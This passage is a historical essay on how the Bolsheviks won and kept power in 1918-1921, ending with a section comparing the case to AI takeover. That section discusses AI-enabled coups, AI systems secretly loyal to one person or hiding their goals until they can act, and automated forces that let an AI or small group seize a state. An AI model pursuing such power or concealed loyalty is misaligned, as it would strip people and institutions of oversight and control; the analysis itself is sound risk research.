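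Most of that difference comes from the size of the country. Petrograd had about 2.7 million inhabitants, and the territory that became the Soviet Union had about 139 million in 1920, some fifty times as many. The Bolsheviks used fewer fighters per inhabitant to hold the country than to take the city. Their fighters made up nearly one per cent of Petrograd's population in October 1917 and half of one per cent of the country's in October 1920.

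The ratio also does not account for time. The operations in Petrograd lasted about a day. Keeping 383,000 fighters in the field for two years takes some 280 million days of service, about 11,000 times as many as the rising took. Days of service are a better measure of what it took to hold the country, because the regime had to keep replacing men who deserted, fell ill or died.

These numbers don't measure how many people the Bolsheviks needed. In December 1919 a member of the Western Front's military council told Lenin that a million well-fed and well-clothed soldiers would be far better than three million who were "half-starved, half-naked, half-shod". Figes thinks the government could have cut the army early in 1920 without danger. The army was large partly because its soldiers were so poorly trained and supplied that, as Figes notes, the Reds needed at least four men for every White. And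 in 1920 many Red soldiers were fighting Poland, which is a different task from making Russians obey.

The ratio of fighters therefore gives some indication of how much force the Bolsheviks used against armed opponents, while the ratio of troops on paper better reflects how many people they had to register, feed and keep from going home, which was the harder job.

### The dead

In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (2011), Markevich and Harrison estimate 13 million excess deaths between 1914 and 1923 on the territory that became the Soviet Union. They reconstructed the population year by year from censuses, birth and death rates and migration, and subtracted the deaths expected in peacetime. About 1.6 million of the dead were soldiers of the world war. The other 11.4 million include civilians who died before 1918 and victims of the famine of 1921 and 1922.

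Estimates for the civil war alone are a little lower. Evan Mawdsley, a British historian of the war, puts the dead at 7 to 10 million. *Violence to Velvet* gives 10.5 million, as does the historian Jonathan Smele. The totals depend on which end date is used. According to 1914-1918-online's *Russian Civil War*, the struggle between two organised governments ended with the defeat of the last White commander in November 1920, but the Red Army went on fighting until July 1921. The worst of the famine came after both dates, although requisitioning and war had helped to cause it.

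| Cause | Estimated deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Red Army, killed or died before reaching hospital | 260,000 | Army records, incomplete |
| Red Army, died in hospital of wounds or disease | 617,000 | Army records, incomplete |
| Cheka executions | 13,000 to 200,000 | Official count at the low end, extrapolation at the high end |
| Typhus | 2 to 3 million | Extrapolation from registered cases |
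| Famine of 1921 and 1922 | about 5 million | Population statistics |

The two army figures come from the Russian military historian G. F. Krivosheev. The causes in the table add up to between eight and nine million deaths, not counting White soldiers, victims of pogroms and peasant risings, or people who died of cholera, influenza and other diseases. That fits the overall estimates fairly well. Deaths from hunger and disease are hard to separate, because typhus spread among people who were already starving and travelling in search of food.

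Combat and execution account for a small part of the total in all of these estimates. The Red Army lost 294,000 men between February and April 1920, of whom only 20,000 were dead or wounded. A 1928 Soviet study found that civilians made up 91 per cent of the civil war's dead and wounded, compared with 63 per cent in the First World War.

### The collapse of the economy

Markevich and Harrison also calculated national income for each year, at 1913 prices and within the later Soviet borders.

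| Year | National income (1913 = 100) | Large-scale industry (1913 = 100) | Agriculture (1913 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 82 | 73 | 80 |
| 1918 | 50 | 31 | 61 |
| 1919 | 43 | 17 | 53 |
| 1920 | 42 | 17 | 50 |
| 1921 | 38 | 16 | 45 |

In the spring of 1919 the average Petrograd worker ate fewer than 1,600 calories a day. By the end of the war money wages were worth about 4 per cent of their prewar value, and people lived on rations, stocks and barter. The Red Army was smaller than the tsar's had been at its peak, but it took a larger share of national income, more than 10 per cent in 1920, because national income had fallen so far.

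Half of the total fall in industrial output came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting between Reds and Whites. Markevich and Harrison take this as strong evidence that confiscation and rule by decree did more damage than the war itself. The timing does count against blaming the battles. But in 1918 Germany also occupied Ukraine, the Reds lost the Urals, and factories in the north ran out of coal and raw materials regardless of who owned them. The data for that year are also the poorest. The case for blaming policy is stronger in agriculture, because under the quotas a peasant who grew more than the family needed could expect to lose the surplus. Harvests were bad in 1919 and 1920, and when the harvest failed again in 1921, the countryside had no reserves left and famine followed.

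The state was therefore collecting more grain each year from a shrinking harvest to feed an army that Figes thinks was larger than the economy could support. Markevich and Harrison compare Russia's economic losses with those of the American Civil War, in which production in the defeated Confederate states fell by about half. Russia's losses were similar or worse, even though the Bolsheviks won.

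## How close the Bolsheviks came to losing, and why they won

By February 1918 no major city openly opposed the Bolshevik government, according to Mawdsley (2014), in *International Responses to the Russian Civil War (Russian Empire)*. Six months later the government had lost the middle Volga, much of the Urals and Siberia. In October 1919 one White army was 250 miles from Moscow and another was on the edge of Petrograd. In March 1921, with the Whites beaten, the Bolsheviks faced a revolt at the Kronstadt naval base, which had sent about 5,000 men to help take Petrograd in 1917.

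### The Volga in the summer of 1918

The worst threat of 1918 came from the Czech Legion, about 40,000 men, many of them former prisoners of war, whom Russia had recruited to fight Austria-Hungary. In May, on their way to join the Allies in France, they mutinied because they feared that the Soviet authorities would disarm them. Their trains stretched from the Volga to the Far East, so they could take the towns along the line, and local opponents of the Bolsheviks took over behind them. Much as in Petrograd, a fairly small, disciplined force seized control, this time of the main line of communication across Siberia, when few people there would fight for the government.

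In June members of the dissolved Constituent Assembly, most of them Socialist Revolutionaries, set up a rival government under Czech protection in Samara, about 550 miles east of Moscow. It was known as Komuch. Its troops and the Czechs took Simbirsk in July and Kazan, some 450 miles from Moscow, in the first week of August. Meanwhile, in July, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries killed the German ambassador and rose in revolt in Moscow, and officers rebelled in Yaroslavl, north-east of Moscow. On the Don, General Krasnov, who had marched on Petrograd for Kerensky, led a Cossack uprising with German help.

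In his autobiography, *My Life*, Trotsky describes what followed at Sviyazhsk, the nearest large station to Kazan, beside a bridge over the Volga. The troops there had already fled from two cities and were ready to flee again. One fresh regiment left the line with its commander and commissar, seized a steamer and prepared to sail for Nizhny Novgorod. A man named Markin went after it in an improvised gunboat with about twenty men, and the deserters surrendered without a shot. Trotsky's field court sentenced the commander, the commissar and several soldiers to death. On 28 August a White detachment cut the railway behind the town, and the whole crew of Trotsky's train, including the cook, helped hold the Whites off for eight hours.

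Trotsky wrote that the revolution was "hanging by a thread" and that a single company or commissar could have decided its fate. He was writing in exile and defending his record against Stalin's historians, so he had reason to exaggerate the danger. Mawdsley calls the fighting near Kazan a skirmish. Komuch was divided, and most of its soldiers were Czechs who had not come to Russia to decide who governed it. It could raise few men of its own, even though the Volga was among the regions where the Socialist Revolutionaries had won 70 per cent of the vote.

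The two accounts are compatible. The forces were so small that a few hundred men might have turned the battle, and Trotsky thought the road from Nizhny Novgorod to Moscow was practically open. The Bolsheviks could have lost the capital that summer. But whoever took Moscow would have had to hold it, and Komuch, which could barely hold Samara, was less able to do that than the Bolsheviks were.

Germany also stood in the Whites' way. Its officers told Trotsky that if the Whites approached Moscow from the east, German troops would advance from the west. Such an advance would have brought down the Bolsheviks too, but in the meantime Berlin left Lenin's weak government alone because it preferred it to any likely successor. The Red Army could therefore send units raised to face the Germans to the Volga instead. It retook Kazan in September and Samara soon afterwards.

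### Kolchak, Denikin and Yudenich in 1919

Germany's defeat in November 1918 left Ukraine and the Baltic coast open to whichever army got there first. That month a coup in Omsk, in western Siberia, replaced the weak successor of Komuch with a dictator, Admiral Alexander Kolchak. He attacked in early March 1919 with more than 100,000 fighters against a Red force of about the same size, took Ufa and by late April was close to the Volga. The Reds counter-attacked on 28 April and by midsummer had driven him back across the Urals. Omsk fell in November. The Czechs guarding Kolchak handed him over at Irkutsk, and the Bolsheviks shot him in February 1920.

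Denikin was more dangerous. He commanded the Don and Kuban Cossacks as well as the Volunteer Army, which former tsarist officers had founded. On 3 July 1919 he ordered an advance on Moscow. A larger Red force tried to stop him in August and failed. His troops took Kursk in September and Orel, about 110 miles from the arsenal at Tula, in mid-October. General Nikolai Yudenich attacked Petrograd from Estonia at the same time and reached the Pulkovo Heights, where the Red Guards had stopped Krasnov two years earlier. Lenin was willing to give the city up, but Trotsky persuaded the party's leaders to defend it.

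| Fighting in 1919 | White troops | Red troops | Reds per White | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern front, August | 144,000 | 185,000 | 1.3 | White victory |
| Southern front, mid-October | 70,000 | 115,500 | 1.7 | Red victory |
| Orel and Kursk, from 11 October | 24,000 | 59,000 | 2.5 | Red victory |
| Petrograd, from 28 September | 18,500 | 40,000 | 2.2 | Red victory |

The Orel figures cover part of the southern front, so they overlap with the row above, and the counts for August and October may not include the same armies. Still, the Reds' advantage in numbers was small when they lost and had grown by the time they won. They increased it by moving troops. On 22 September the Latvian rifle division, one of their best, began to transfer from the western front, according to Pygmy Wars' *Shock vs Shock*, a military history hobbyist's account. It credits the dense rail network around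 Moscow and says Denikin had lost two months occupying Ukraine.

Denikin put the Bolsheviks in real danger in October 1919, though probably in less than at Kazan, where they had hardly any army to move. He did not need to control the whole country to beat them, because taking Moscow and Tula would have deprived them of their railway hub and much of their ammunition. But in August he had about 100 men for each kilometre of a southern front some 1,400 kilometres long. As he advanced he also had to garrison what he took, and that autumn the anarchist Nestor Makhno's peasant army was raiding towns and railways behind him. He had almost no reserves, while the Reds could still bring up troops from other fronts.

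### Poland, Wrangel and the revolts of 1920 and 1921

In late April 1920 Poland invaded Ukraine, and in May it took Kiev. Its leader, Józef Piłsudski, wanted a federation of border states under Polish leadership and was not trying to take Moscow. The Red Army drove the Poles out in June and advanced to the Vistula, near Warsaw, hoping to carry the revolution into Germany. The Poles defeated it there in August, and by October the front was close to where it had been in the spring. Meanwhile, General Pyotr Wrangel, Denikin's successor, had attacked from the Crimea. By the end he had about 40,000 men against nearly 190,000 Reds, who broke into the peninsula in November. About 150,000 soldiers and civilians fled by sea.

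The revolts that followed were a different kind of danger because they came from people the Bolsheviks claimed to represent. In Tambov province, about 260 miles south-east of Moscow, Alexander Antonov and his brother led a peasant rising that began in the autumn of 1920 and lasted nearly a year. At its height it had tens of thousands of fighters. In a history of the revolt, Landis (2008) finds that it ended only after the government had made concessions to the peasants and sent in tens of thousands of troops.

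About 15,000 sailors and soldiers rebelled in early March 1921 at Kronstadt, a naval base on an island some 20 miles from Petrograd. They demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, freedom for the other socialist parties and an end to the armed squads that confiscated food. An assault across the frozen sea failed on 8 March. The government had to take the island before the ice melted, because after that it would need ships, and the rebels had the warships. About 50,000 troops attacked on the night of 16 March and had taken the base by the 18th.

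Neither rising came close to overthrowing the government. Mawdsley gives three reasons: the Bolsheviks had all the organised military force, the discontented had no organised leaders, and the government gave up forced requisitioning. The lack of leaders had mattered less in February 1917, because other politicians were ready to take power. By 1921 the Bolsheviks had banned or broken the parties that might have taken it.

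### What foreign intervention amounted to

Soviet historians, following Stalin, described the war as three campaigns by the Entente, the wartime alliance led by Britain and France. This is a great exaggeration, judging by the number of troops sent. Japan sent the most, 72,000 men, according to *Siberian Intervention 1918-1922* (Dunscomb, 2018). They stayed in eastern Siberia, thousands of miles from the main fronts, and left in October 1922 having gained nothing. The United States sent about 13,000 in total to Siberia and the Arctic ports. A French-led force of several tens of thousands began landing at Odessa in December 1918, found that nobody controlled the area inland, and abandoned the port in April.

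Supplies mattered more. History Revealed notes that Britain sent Denikin arms worth millions of pounds. The usual figures for 1919 and early 1920 are about 200,000 rifles, 6,000 machine-guns and 1,100 artillery pieces. That is more than one rifle for each of the 144,000 men he had in August 1919, so his advance probably depended on the shipments. The shipments could not provide the reserves or administration he lacked.

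Mawdsley argues that the most important intervention was the German and Austrian one of 1918. It took Ukraine from the Bolsheviks and sheltered the Don Cossacks, who protected the Volunteer Army while it grew. Until November 1918 the Allies were in Russia mainly to fight Germany. Victory removed that purpose just as their fleets became able to reach the Black Sea, and by then their armies were demobilising and their voters were tired of war. The Allies' half-heartedness helped the Reds a good deal, and its causes had nothing to do with who held Petrograd or Moscow.

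### The centre against the edges

Most historians begin explaining the Red victory with geography. The Bolsheviks held the centre of European Russia throughout the war, and with it the better railways and telegraphs, according to EBSCO's reference article on the war. The centre was also the most industrial part of the country and held much of what the tsar's government had stockpiled for the world war. By the usual estimates, some 60 million people lived there, while Kolchak and Denikin each started with fewer than 10 million in their territory. The Reds could lose hundreds of thousands of men to desertion and call up more, which the Whites could not do.

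The two White leaders, Kolchak and Denikin, were about 2,000 miles apart, with the Reds between them. Kolchak attacked in March and was retreating by June, before Denikin began his drive on Moscow in July. The Reds could therefore fight them one at a time, using the same railways and some of the same divisions against both.

Of all the explanations for the Bolshevik victory, control of the centre depends most on holding Petrograd and Moscow. The main railway lines met in Moscow, and many of the workers and arms factories were in or near the two cities. But the Bolsheviks had to win Moscow and the factory towns separately after taking Petrograd. In August 1918 they held the centre and were still losing, because they had not yet turned its people and supplies into an army.

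### What the Whites offered

The Whites had little to offer the peasants. Their leaders promised to settle the land question later, and in many places landowners came back behind the armies. Mawdsley writes that Denikin's political programme was rudimentary and essentially reactionary, and that he could not use it to exploit the discontent on the Red side. The peasants were not committed to the Bolsheviks either. Lenin thought that their wavering, as they lived under one side and then the other, had decided the war "in the long run".

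Lenin was right that the peasants compared the two sides, but too optimistic in supposing that the comparison would settle their loyalty. After White cavalry raided Tambov province in August 1919, the authorities reported record numbers of deserters giving themselves up and a rise in volunteers. A year later, with the Whites almost gone, the largest peasant revolt of the period broke out there.

The Whites also fought for "Russia one and indivisible" while operating among Ukrainians, Estonians and others who wanted to leave it. Finland had an army within reach of Petrograd, but Kolchak would not recognise Finnish independence, and Finland did not join Yudenich's attack. The Poles had fought the Reds since early 1919 but did not attack during Denikin's advance, partly because Piłsudski expected a White Russia to want Poland back. This allowed the Reds to move the Latvian division away from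 the west. Denikin's generals also quarrelled with the Cossacks, who wanted autonomy.

Komuch is evidence that better policies alone would not have won the war for the Bolsheviks' opponents. It accepted the land seizures, supported an elected assembly and represented the party most peasants had voted for, but it lasted about four months. Peasants who already had the land saw no reason to leave home and fight for a government that would let them keep it. The Whites' policies hurt them badly in 1919, but a popular programme was not enough without an army and a state to go with it.

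The Bolsheviks' control of the centre helped divide their enemies. Because they held Moscow, their enemies had to gather on the edges of the old empire, where most of the Cossacks and national minorities lived, and Russian nationalists there were bound to quarrel with both groups.

### Organisation and luck

The Bolsheviks had one party and one government, while their opponents had several of each. But the Red Army was not well organised when it fled Kazan in 1918, and it improved under attack. After Kazan fell, the party sent thousands of its members to the front. Most of the younger ones could not use a rifle, but they steadied the units they joined. In March 1919, as Kolchak attacked, a party congress confirmed central control of the army and resolved to win over the "middle peasants", who supplied most of the conscripts and grain. When Cossack cavalry proved too fast for infantry, the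 Reds raised a large body of cavalry, which became their main striking force against Denikin.

These are signs of a capable organisation, but also of one that had room to make mistakes. The Bolsheviks lost Kazan, Ufa, Kursk and Orel and could fall back on Moscow and try again each time, while each White army had only one offensive, which failed. Good organisation probably explains why the Bolsheviks used their advantages better than Kerensky, who had held the same cities, but those advantages gave them time to become organised.

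In his 1920 pamphlet *"Left-Wing" Communism*, Lenin repeated his point that it had been easy to start a revolution in Russia, and named four conditions that had helped. The party could offer to end an exhausting war. The great powers were too busy fighting each other to unite against it. The country's "enormous size" and poor communications made it possible to survive a long civil war. And the peasants already had a revolutionary programme that the party could adopt and carry out as soon as it took power. He did not expect such conditions to recur easily in western Europe.

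Only one of the Bolsheviks' early advantages, the land decree, depended on taking the capital, since an opposition party could not have issued it. Two others had ended by the time Kolchak attacked, because the world war was over. The Bolsheviks had used the months the war gave them to begin building an army.

The Bolsheviks were also lucky. A shell killed Kornilov in the spring of 1918, and Lenin survived being shot that August. Germany collapsed eight months after it dictated the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, and the treaty lapsed. Lenin had gambled on that collapse when he signed, but the Bolsheviks did not cause it. It is hard to say how often they would win if the war could be run again. Either a loss at Kazan or a Polish attack in October 1919 might have beaten them, and both were plausible.

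### Seizures that failed in Finland, Hungary and Bavaria

Socialists took three other capitals in the next two years and lost them all.

| Seizure | Time in control of the capital | Main forces against it |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish Reds, Helsinki | 28 January to 13 April 1918 (75 days) | About 80,000 Finnish Whites and 13,000 Germans |
| Hungarian Soviet Republic, Budapest | 21 March to 1 August 1919 (133 days) | Romanian army, up to about 100,000 |
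| Bavarian soviet republic, Munich | 7 April to 3 May 1919 (26 days) | 30,000 to 40,000 German soldiers and volunteers |

The Finnish Reds are the closest comparison. They took Helsinki quickly and had the industrial south, most of the larger towns and about 80,000 armed men. Their party had won a majority in parliament in 1916, which the Bolsheviks never did in Russia. The Whites held the north and west, conscripted the farmers there, and took the industrial city of Tampere on 6 April after heavy fighting. German troops landed on the south coast on 3 April and captured Helsinki within ten days. The Reds had nowhere to retreat to except Russia. Roughly 38,000 of Finland's three million or so people died, many of them Red prisoners who died of hunger or disease in camps after the war.

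Finland shows how much Lenin's condition about size mattered. The Finnish Reds, like the Bolsheviks, had a capital, railways and factories, but their country was small enough for 13,000 German soldiers to help settle the war within weeks. German troops had also been within reach of Petrograd in March 1918, but the Bolsheviks could move their government 400 miles to Moscow.

Nobody had to fight to take power in Budapest. The liberal government resigned rather than accept an Allied demand to give up more territory, and the Social Democrats took office jointly with the communists under Béla Kun. Kun's army did well against the Czechoslovaks in the spring, but its attack on the Romanians in July failed, and Romanian troops marched into the capital in early August. Lenin blamed the Hungarian Social Democrats for sabotaging the government from within. The government also nationalised the big estates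 instead of dividing them, so it had no land decree to win over the villages.

The Bavarian republic hardly extended beyond Munich and a few nearby towns. Anarchists and independent socialists proclaimed it, and communists took it over within a week. Farmers withheld food from the city. The German government, itself led by Social Democrats, sent regular troops and Freikorps, volunteer units under former officers. They took Munich in early May, and more than 600 people died.

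### Did peasants with land decide it?

Kotkin told Patel that in Germany, Italy and Hungary, peasants with a stake in the existing order supplied the armies that put down the urban left.

The explanation also works well for Finland, where the independent farmers of the west were the core of the White army and many tenants and landless labourers joined the Reds. It partly works for Bavaria, a region of family farms, though the troops who took Munich included many students, officers and men from other parts of Germany.

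Hungary does not fit Kotkin's explanation. Great estates covered much of the country and millions of villagers had little or no land, so by his reasoning it should have resembled Russia, but the Romanian army defeated the revolution there. The Romanian soldiers were mostly peasants too, though, and their king had promised them land in 1917 so that they would keep fighting. The explanation therefore survives in a modified form, that governments could use peasant soldiers against a revolution in the cities when those soldiers had land or expected to get it from the government they served.

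Evidence from within Russia is mixed too. The Cossacks, who held land in return for military service, provided much of Denikin's army, as Kotkin would predict. But Siberia had almost no great landowners, and its peasants, who already farmed the land, should have been natural defenders of order. Many instead fought Kolchak as partisans, because he conscripted their sons and his troops flogged peasants and burned villages. The Red Army was made up mostly of peasants, many of whom had just gained land. Having land gave peasants something to defend, but they judged from experience who was threatening it.

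These cases are too few, and too closely tied to the world war, to show how often seizing a capital leads to lasting power. In all four countries, though, taking the capital was easier than keeping power. That depended on how much territory lay behind the city, whether a foreign army came, and what the new rulers could give people outside the capital.

### Where the victory stopped

The Bolsheviks did not recover the whole empire. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland stayed independent, Poland kept the western parts of Belarus and Ukraine, and Romania kept Bessarabia. The Red Army retook the Caucasus, ending with Georgia in February 1921. Mawdsley calls the outcome "only a half victory" from Lenin's point of view, since the European revolution he had aimed for had failed.

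In several of these countries the new governments also promised land, as the Bolsheviks had. Finland gave its tenants the right to buy their plots in 1918. Estonia broke up the estates of the Baltic German nobles in October 1919, and the Polish parliament passed a land reform in July 1920, as the Red Army advanced on Warsaw. The Bolsheviks had beaten opponents who would not promise land, but they did much worse against governments that promised both land and national independence.

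Peasants also forced the Bolsheviks to retreat. In March 1921, while troops were attacking Kronstadt, the party's Tenth Congress replaced the grain quotas with a tax in kind, the first step of the New Economic Policy. The government set the tax at 240 million poods (3.9 million tonnes), down from a quota of 423 million (6.9 million tonnes) the year before, but still more than it had collected in 1919 to 1920. More importantly, peasants would know in advance what they owed and could sell the rest. The party soon had to allow private trade and small private businesses, though it kept the banks, large industry and foreign trade. The same congress banned factions within the party, and the police were arresting Menshevik and anarchist leaders in Moscow.

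The Bolsheviks secured power in the countryside, in the sense of getting their orders obeyed, partly by withdrawing the order that peasants resisted most. Kotkin points out that through most of the 1920s the peasants owned the land in practice, if not in law. Stalin began taking it back by force at the end of the decade. In Kotkin's account, the regime needed a vast secret police to do this and built much of it in the process.

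## Which features of the case would carry over to an AI

The Bolsheviks gave up the grain quotas in 1921 because they needed the peasants who grew the grain. This kind of dependence on people explains much of why Russia was so hard to hold. It also helps explain why Petrograd was easy to take, since the Provisional Government depended on soldiers who no longer obeyed it. An AI might depend on people much less, in which case some of the Russian evidence would not apply to it.

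The comparison depends on whether an AI seizes power for itself or a few people use AI to seize it. It also changes over time. As long as machines cannot do most physical work, both need human helpers, as Lenin did.

### Soldiers, officers, grain and clerks

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, which gives each group some power over the ruler. They argue that advanced AI would remove that power by letting the ruler replace all three groups. They estimate that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a top human expert, each working around the clock, if the system needs no more computation than a human brain. For physical work they cite a rough estimate that a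 humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might cut to less than $1. A ruler with such a workforce could ignore strikes and replace even the allies who had helped with the coup.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without supposing that anyone stages a coup. It argues that economies and states have served people fairly well because they needed people to take part. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Even brutal regimes in the past relied on people, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. Soldiers and police also limit what a ruler can order because they can refuse, and that limit would disappear if machines did their work.

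The Russian case supports the first half of this argument. Peasants won the right to sell their surplus because the state needed their harvest, and the Red Army did not shoot most deserters because it needed them back. A government whose soldiers did not need food would have had less reason to make either concession.

Whether anyone could build such a workforce soon is much less certain. Cotra, a forecaster at METR, which evaluates AI systems, proposed a demanding test in January 2026. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after all humans had died. Its robots would have to keep the power grid running, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, and build data centres to house them. She thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

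A later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, suggests measuring progress by asking how much output a sector would lose if all its people left. In every major sector, she writes, the answer is still 100 per cent. Tractors and combine harvesters, for example, do nothing without farmers. A sector would reach "adequacy" when machines alone could produce something, however little. It would reach "parity" when removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. She expects AI research to pass these points first, followed by chip and power production.

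Taking over one state requires much less than self-sufficiency, because an AI could buy chips from abroad and pay people to run the power stations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues that "true takeover requires human redundancy". Cotra, however, thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still needing people for important physical work. The Bolsheviks are evidence for her view. They kept power while depending on hostile accountants, former tsarist officers and peasants who had voted for another party, though this dependence forced them to give some of those people what they wanted.

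An AI would also face a different shortage of people. The Bolsheviks had sailors to occupy the State Bank but nobody who understood its accounts. An AI with access to the records could probably do much of a striking ministry's work from the first day, but it would have no sailors to occupy the building. Clerical and planning work is the easiest part of government for machines to take over, while guarding buildings, repairing power lines and growing food are harder.

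### What robots could do by late 2026

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, disagreed about how soon AI will be self-sufficient. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He thinks robot hands are far worse than human ones, and that robots break down too often and cost too much to repair. He also pointed to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks other people might need decades to restart the plants.

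Cotra answered that the robots' main weakness is their software, which is improving fast, and that better AI might make the existing hardware useful. Chip makers would profit from training AI on their workers' unwritten skills, and a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error.

The figures for 2026 favour Lee's account of the present. Makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year, more than five times as many as a year earlier. About as many people took part in the operations that took Petrograd, but few of the robots did useful work. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports an estimate by the market researcher IDC that about 70 per cent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in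 H1 2026*, more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and data collection. The Chinese financial news site Caijing (2026) gives Counterpoint's total as about 22,000, with 13 per cent going to manufacturing and 5 per cent to logistics.

On those figures, factories and warehouses worldwide received about 4,000 humanoids in six months. Caijing also reports that one maker rates its robots at 0.5 to 0.7 of a human worker's output. If all 4,000 performed that well, they would replace 2,000 to 2,800 people. In continuous industrial use, robot hands last from a few weeks to two or three months. A robot that gets each movement right 99 per cent of the time completes ten in a row only about 90 per cent of the time.

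Some trials of humanoid robots have gone well. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, and Figure's robots loaded over 90,000 metal parts in 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Sellers notes that each deployment covers one task in one controlled area. Simpler machines do far more, with five million industrial robots now working in factories worldwide (Euronews, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested*, 2026). But these machines usually work alongside people. Lee says a cheap fixed robot can do 90 per cent of a job if a person sets the box of parts beside it.

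The figures are weaker evidence about the 2030s because production is growing so fast. IDC expects annual shipments of humanoids to exceed 750,000 by 2030. If an AI needed ten million robots that could each do a person's work, making them would take about 13 years at 750,000 a year, but less than four years if production doubled annually. Durability could matter more than either rate. If each robot wore out after a year, steady production of 750,000 a year would never keep more than 750,000 working. The country where the takeover happened would also matter, since Chinese manufacturers built about 95 per cent of the humanoids shipped in early 2026.

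Cotra and Lee also discussed a halfway stage, in which an AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the physical work it cannot. Cotra thought thousands of people might be enough, given millions of robots. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because small manual jobs are scattered across places like mines, crawl spaces and telephone poles. He expected this stage to be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people altogether, and hoped nobody would accept it.

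The Russian evidence is most relevant at this stage. People who unwillingly obeyed the Bolsheviks threshed badly, hid grain and went home for the harvest. An AI could watch its workers much more closely than a food detachment could watch a village. It would catch more of this resistance, but it would still have to replace the people it caught.

### Copies that do not desert

Between three and four million men deserted from the Red Army, and the government held its former tsarist officers partly by threatening their families. AI systems don't get hungry or have crops to bring in, so they would not desert for those reasons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that developers could also make an AI workforce loyal to one person, whereas a ruler has to earn and keep the allegiance of human soldiers. In one of their scenarios, a government under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace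 soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots follow some illegal orders.

An AI's loyalty could also be secret. In the researchers' example, the head of an AI company has its AI systems make the next generation secretly loyal to that person. That generation does the same to its successors, and some of these systems end up in the army. The researchers point to experiments in which AI systems have hidden their goals until they could act on them. The garrison changed sides more openly. Its regiments debated and voted, and Kerensky could have learned from the newspapers which of them he had lost. A government whose machines had a hidden loyalty might get no such warning.

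When the faculty of the General Staff academy changed sides in 1918, the Red Army went on fighting with its other officers. But if thousands of machines run the same AI system, a flaw or hidden loyalty in one is probably in all of them, so the whole force could fail on the same day. A defender who found the problem in one machine would also know to suspect the rest.

A small group that used AI to seize power would also have to trust the AI, which might take power for itself once the coup had succeeded. Lenin's government had a similar fear about its officers, but its commissars could read an officer's orders and judge whether they made sense. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI may work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise. The Bolsheviks also took officers' relatives hostage to deter betrayal, which a ruler could not do with an AI.

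An AI acting for itself avoids this problem with exact copies but not necessarily with improved versions. If it trained a more capable successor, it would need to know that the successor shared its aims, which is the same problem human developers have with AI today.

All of this assumes that machines can replace soldiers. Until they can, the conspirators need people, who could refuse or inform the police. Zinoviev and Kamenev, for example, made the Bolsheviks' plans public a week before the rising. So at first, anyone attempting a takeover faces roughly the usual problem of keeping people loyal. Once machines replaced soldiers, routine losses from disloyalty would fall, but a single failure could be much more damaging.

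### Whether a modern state's forces would stand aside

Few modern governments have a capital garrison as mutinous as Petrograd's was in 1917. Soldiers in a stable democracy receive regular pay, do not elect committees to approve their orders, and seldom face two bodies that both claim to be the legitimate authority. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that coups in such countries have been rare.

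An AI or a technology company that tried to seize power in its own name would also lack anything like the Petrograd Soviet, a respected body that the Bolsheviks could act through.

The best answer is that forces can stand aside without being disaffected. When the person seizing power already heads the government, soldiers help by obeying orders. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president installs AI systems throughout the executive, with instructions to put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest, but the courts allow the change and the president goes on replacing staff. This requires no mutiny and has little in common with October, when the people seizing power held no office in the government they overthrew.

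Uncertainty can also keep soldiers in their barracks, because units that cannot tell who is in command often wait. An AI that was good at strategy might exploit a crisis in which the chain of command was already unclear. This would be risky, though, because undecided units can turn against whoever is trying to seize power, as some of Petrograd's did in July 1917.

Automation could make the soldiers' attitude irrelevant. Planned Obsolescence describes the extreme case, in which every country relies entirely on automated forces and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. Governments would first have to hand their armies over to machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think militaries would be cautious about this, but that competition might hurry them. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough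 of it to stage a coup.

Automated forces could also be harder to paralyse than human ones. The cadets in the Winter Palace lost heart when their bread ran out and no reinforcements came. Machines that obeyed the law and rejected illegal orders would have stayed at their posts. Much therefore depends on whom the machines obey, and governments and developers will decide that well before any crisis.

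### Divided opponents

The Bolsheviks' enemies could not unite, and opponents of an AI might also be divided, for economic reasons. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose business to firms that do not. Firms and governments might then keep handing work to AI even if most would prefer that everyone stopped. Kulveit and colleagues add that states could use AI to influence culture, which might make it harder for people to organise resistance.

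In Russia, the Reds benefited because the Whites were split among several governments. Having several competing AI developers could instead help the defenders of a state, as long as at least one developer was willing to resist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar judge the risk of a coup to be much higher if one project is far ahead, though still serious with several. A company with a rival of similar ability could not count on having the best plans or cyber defences.

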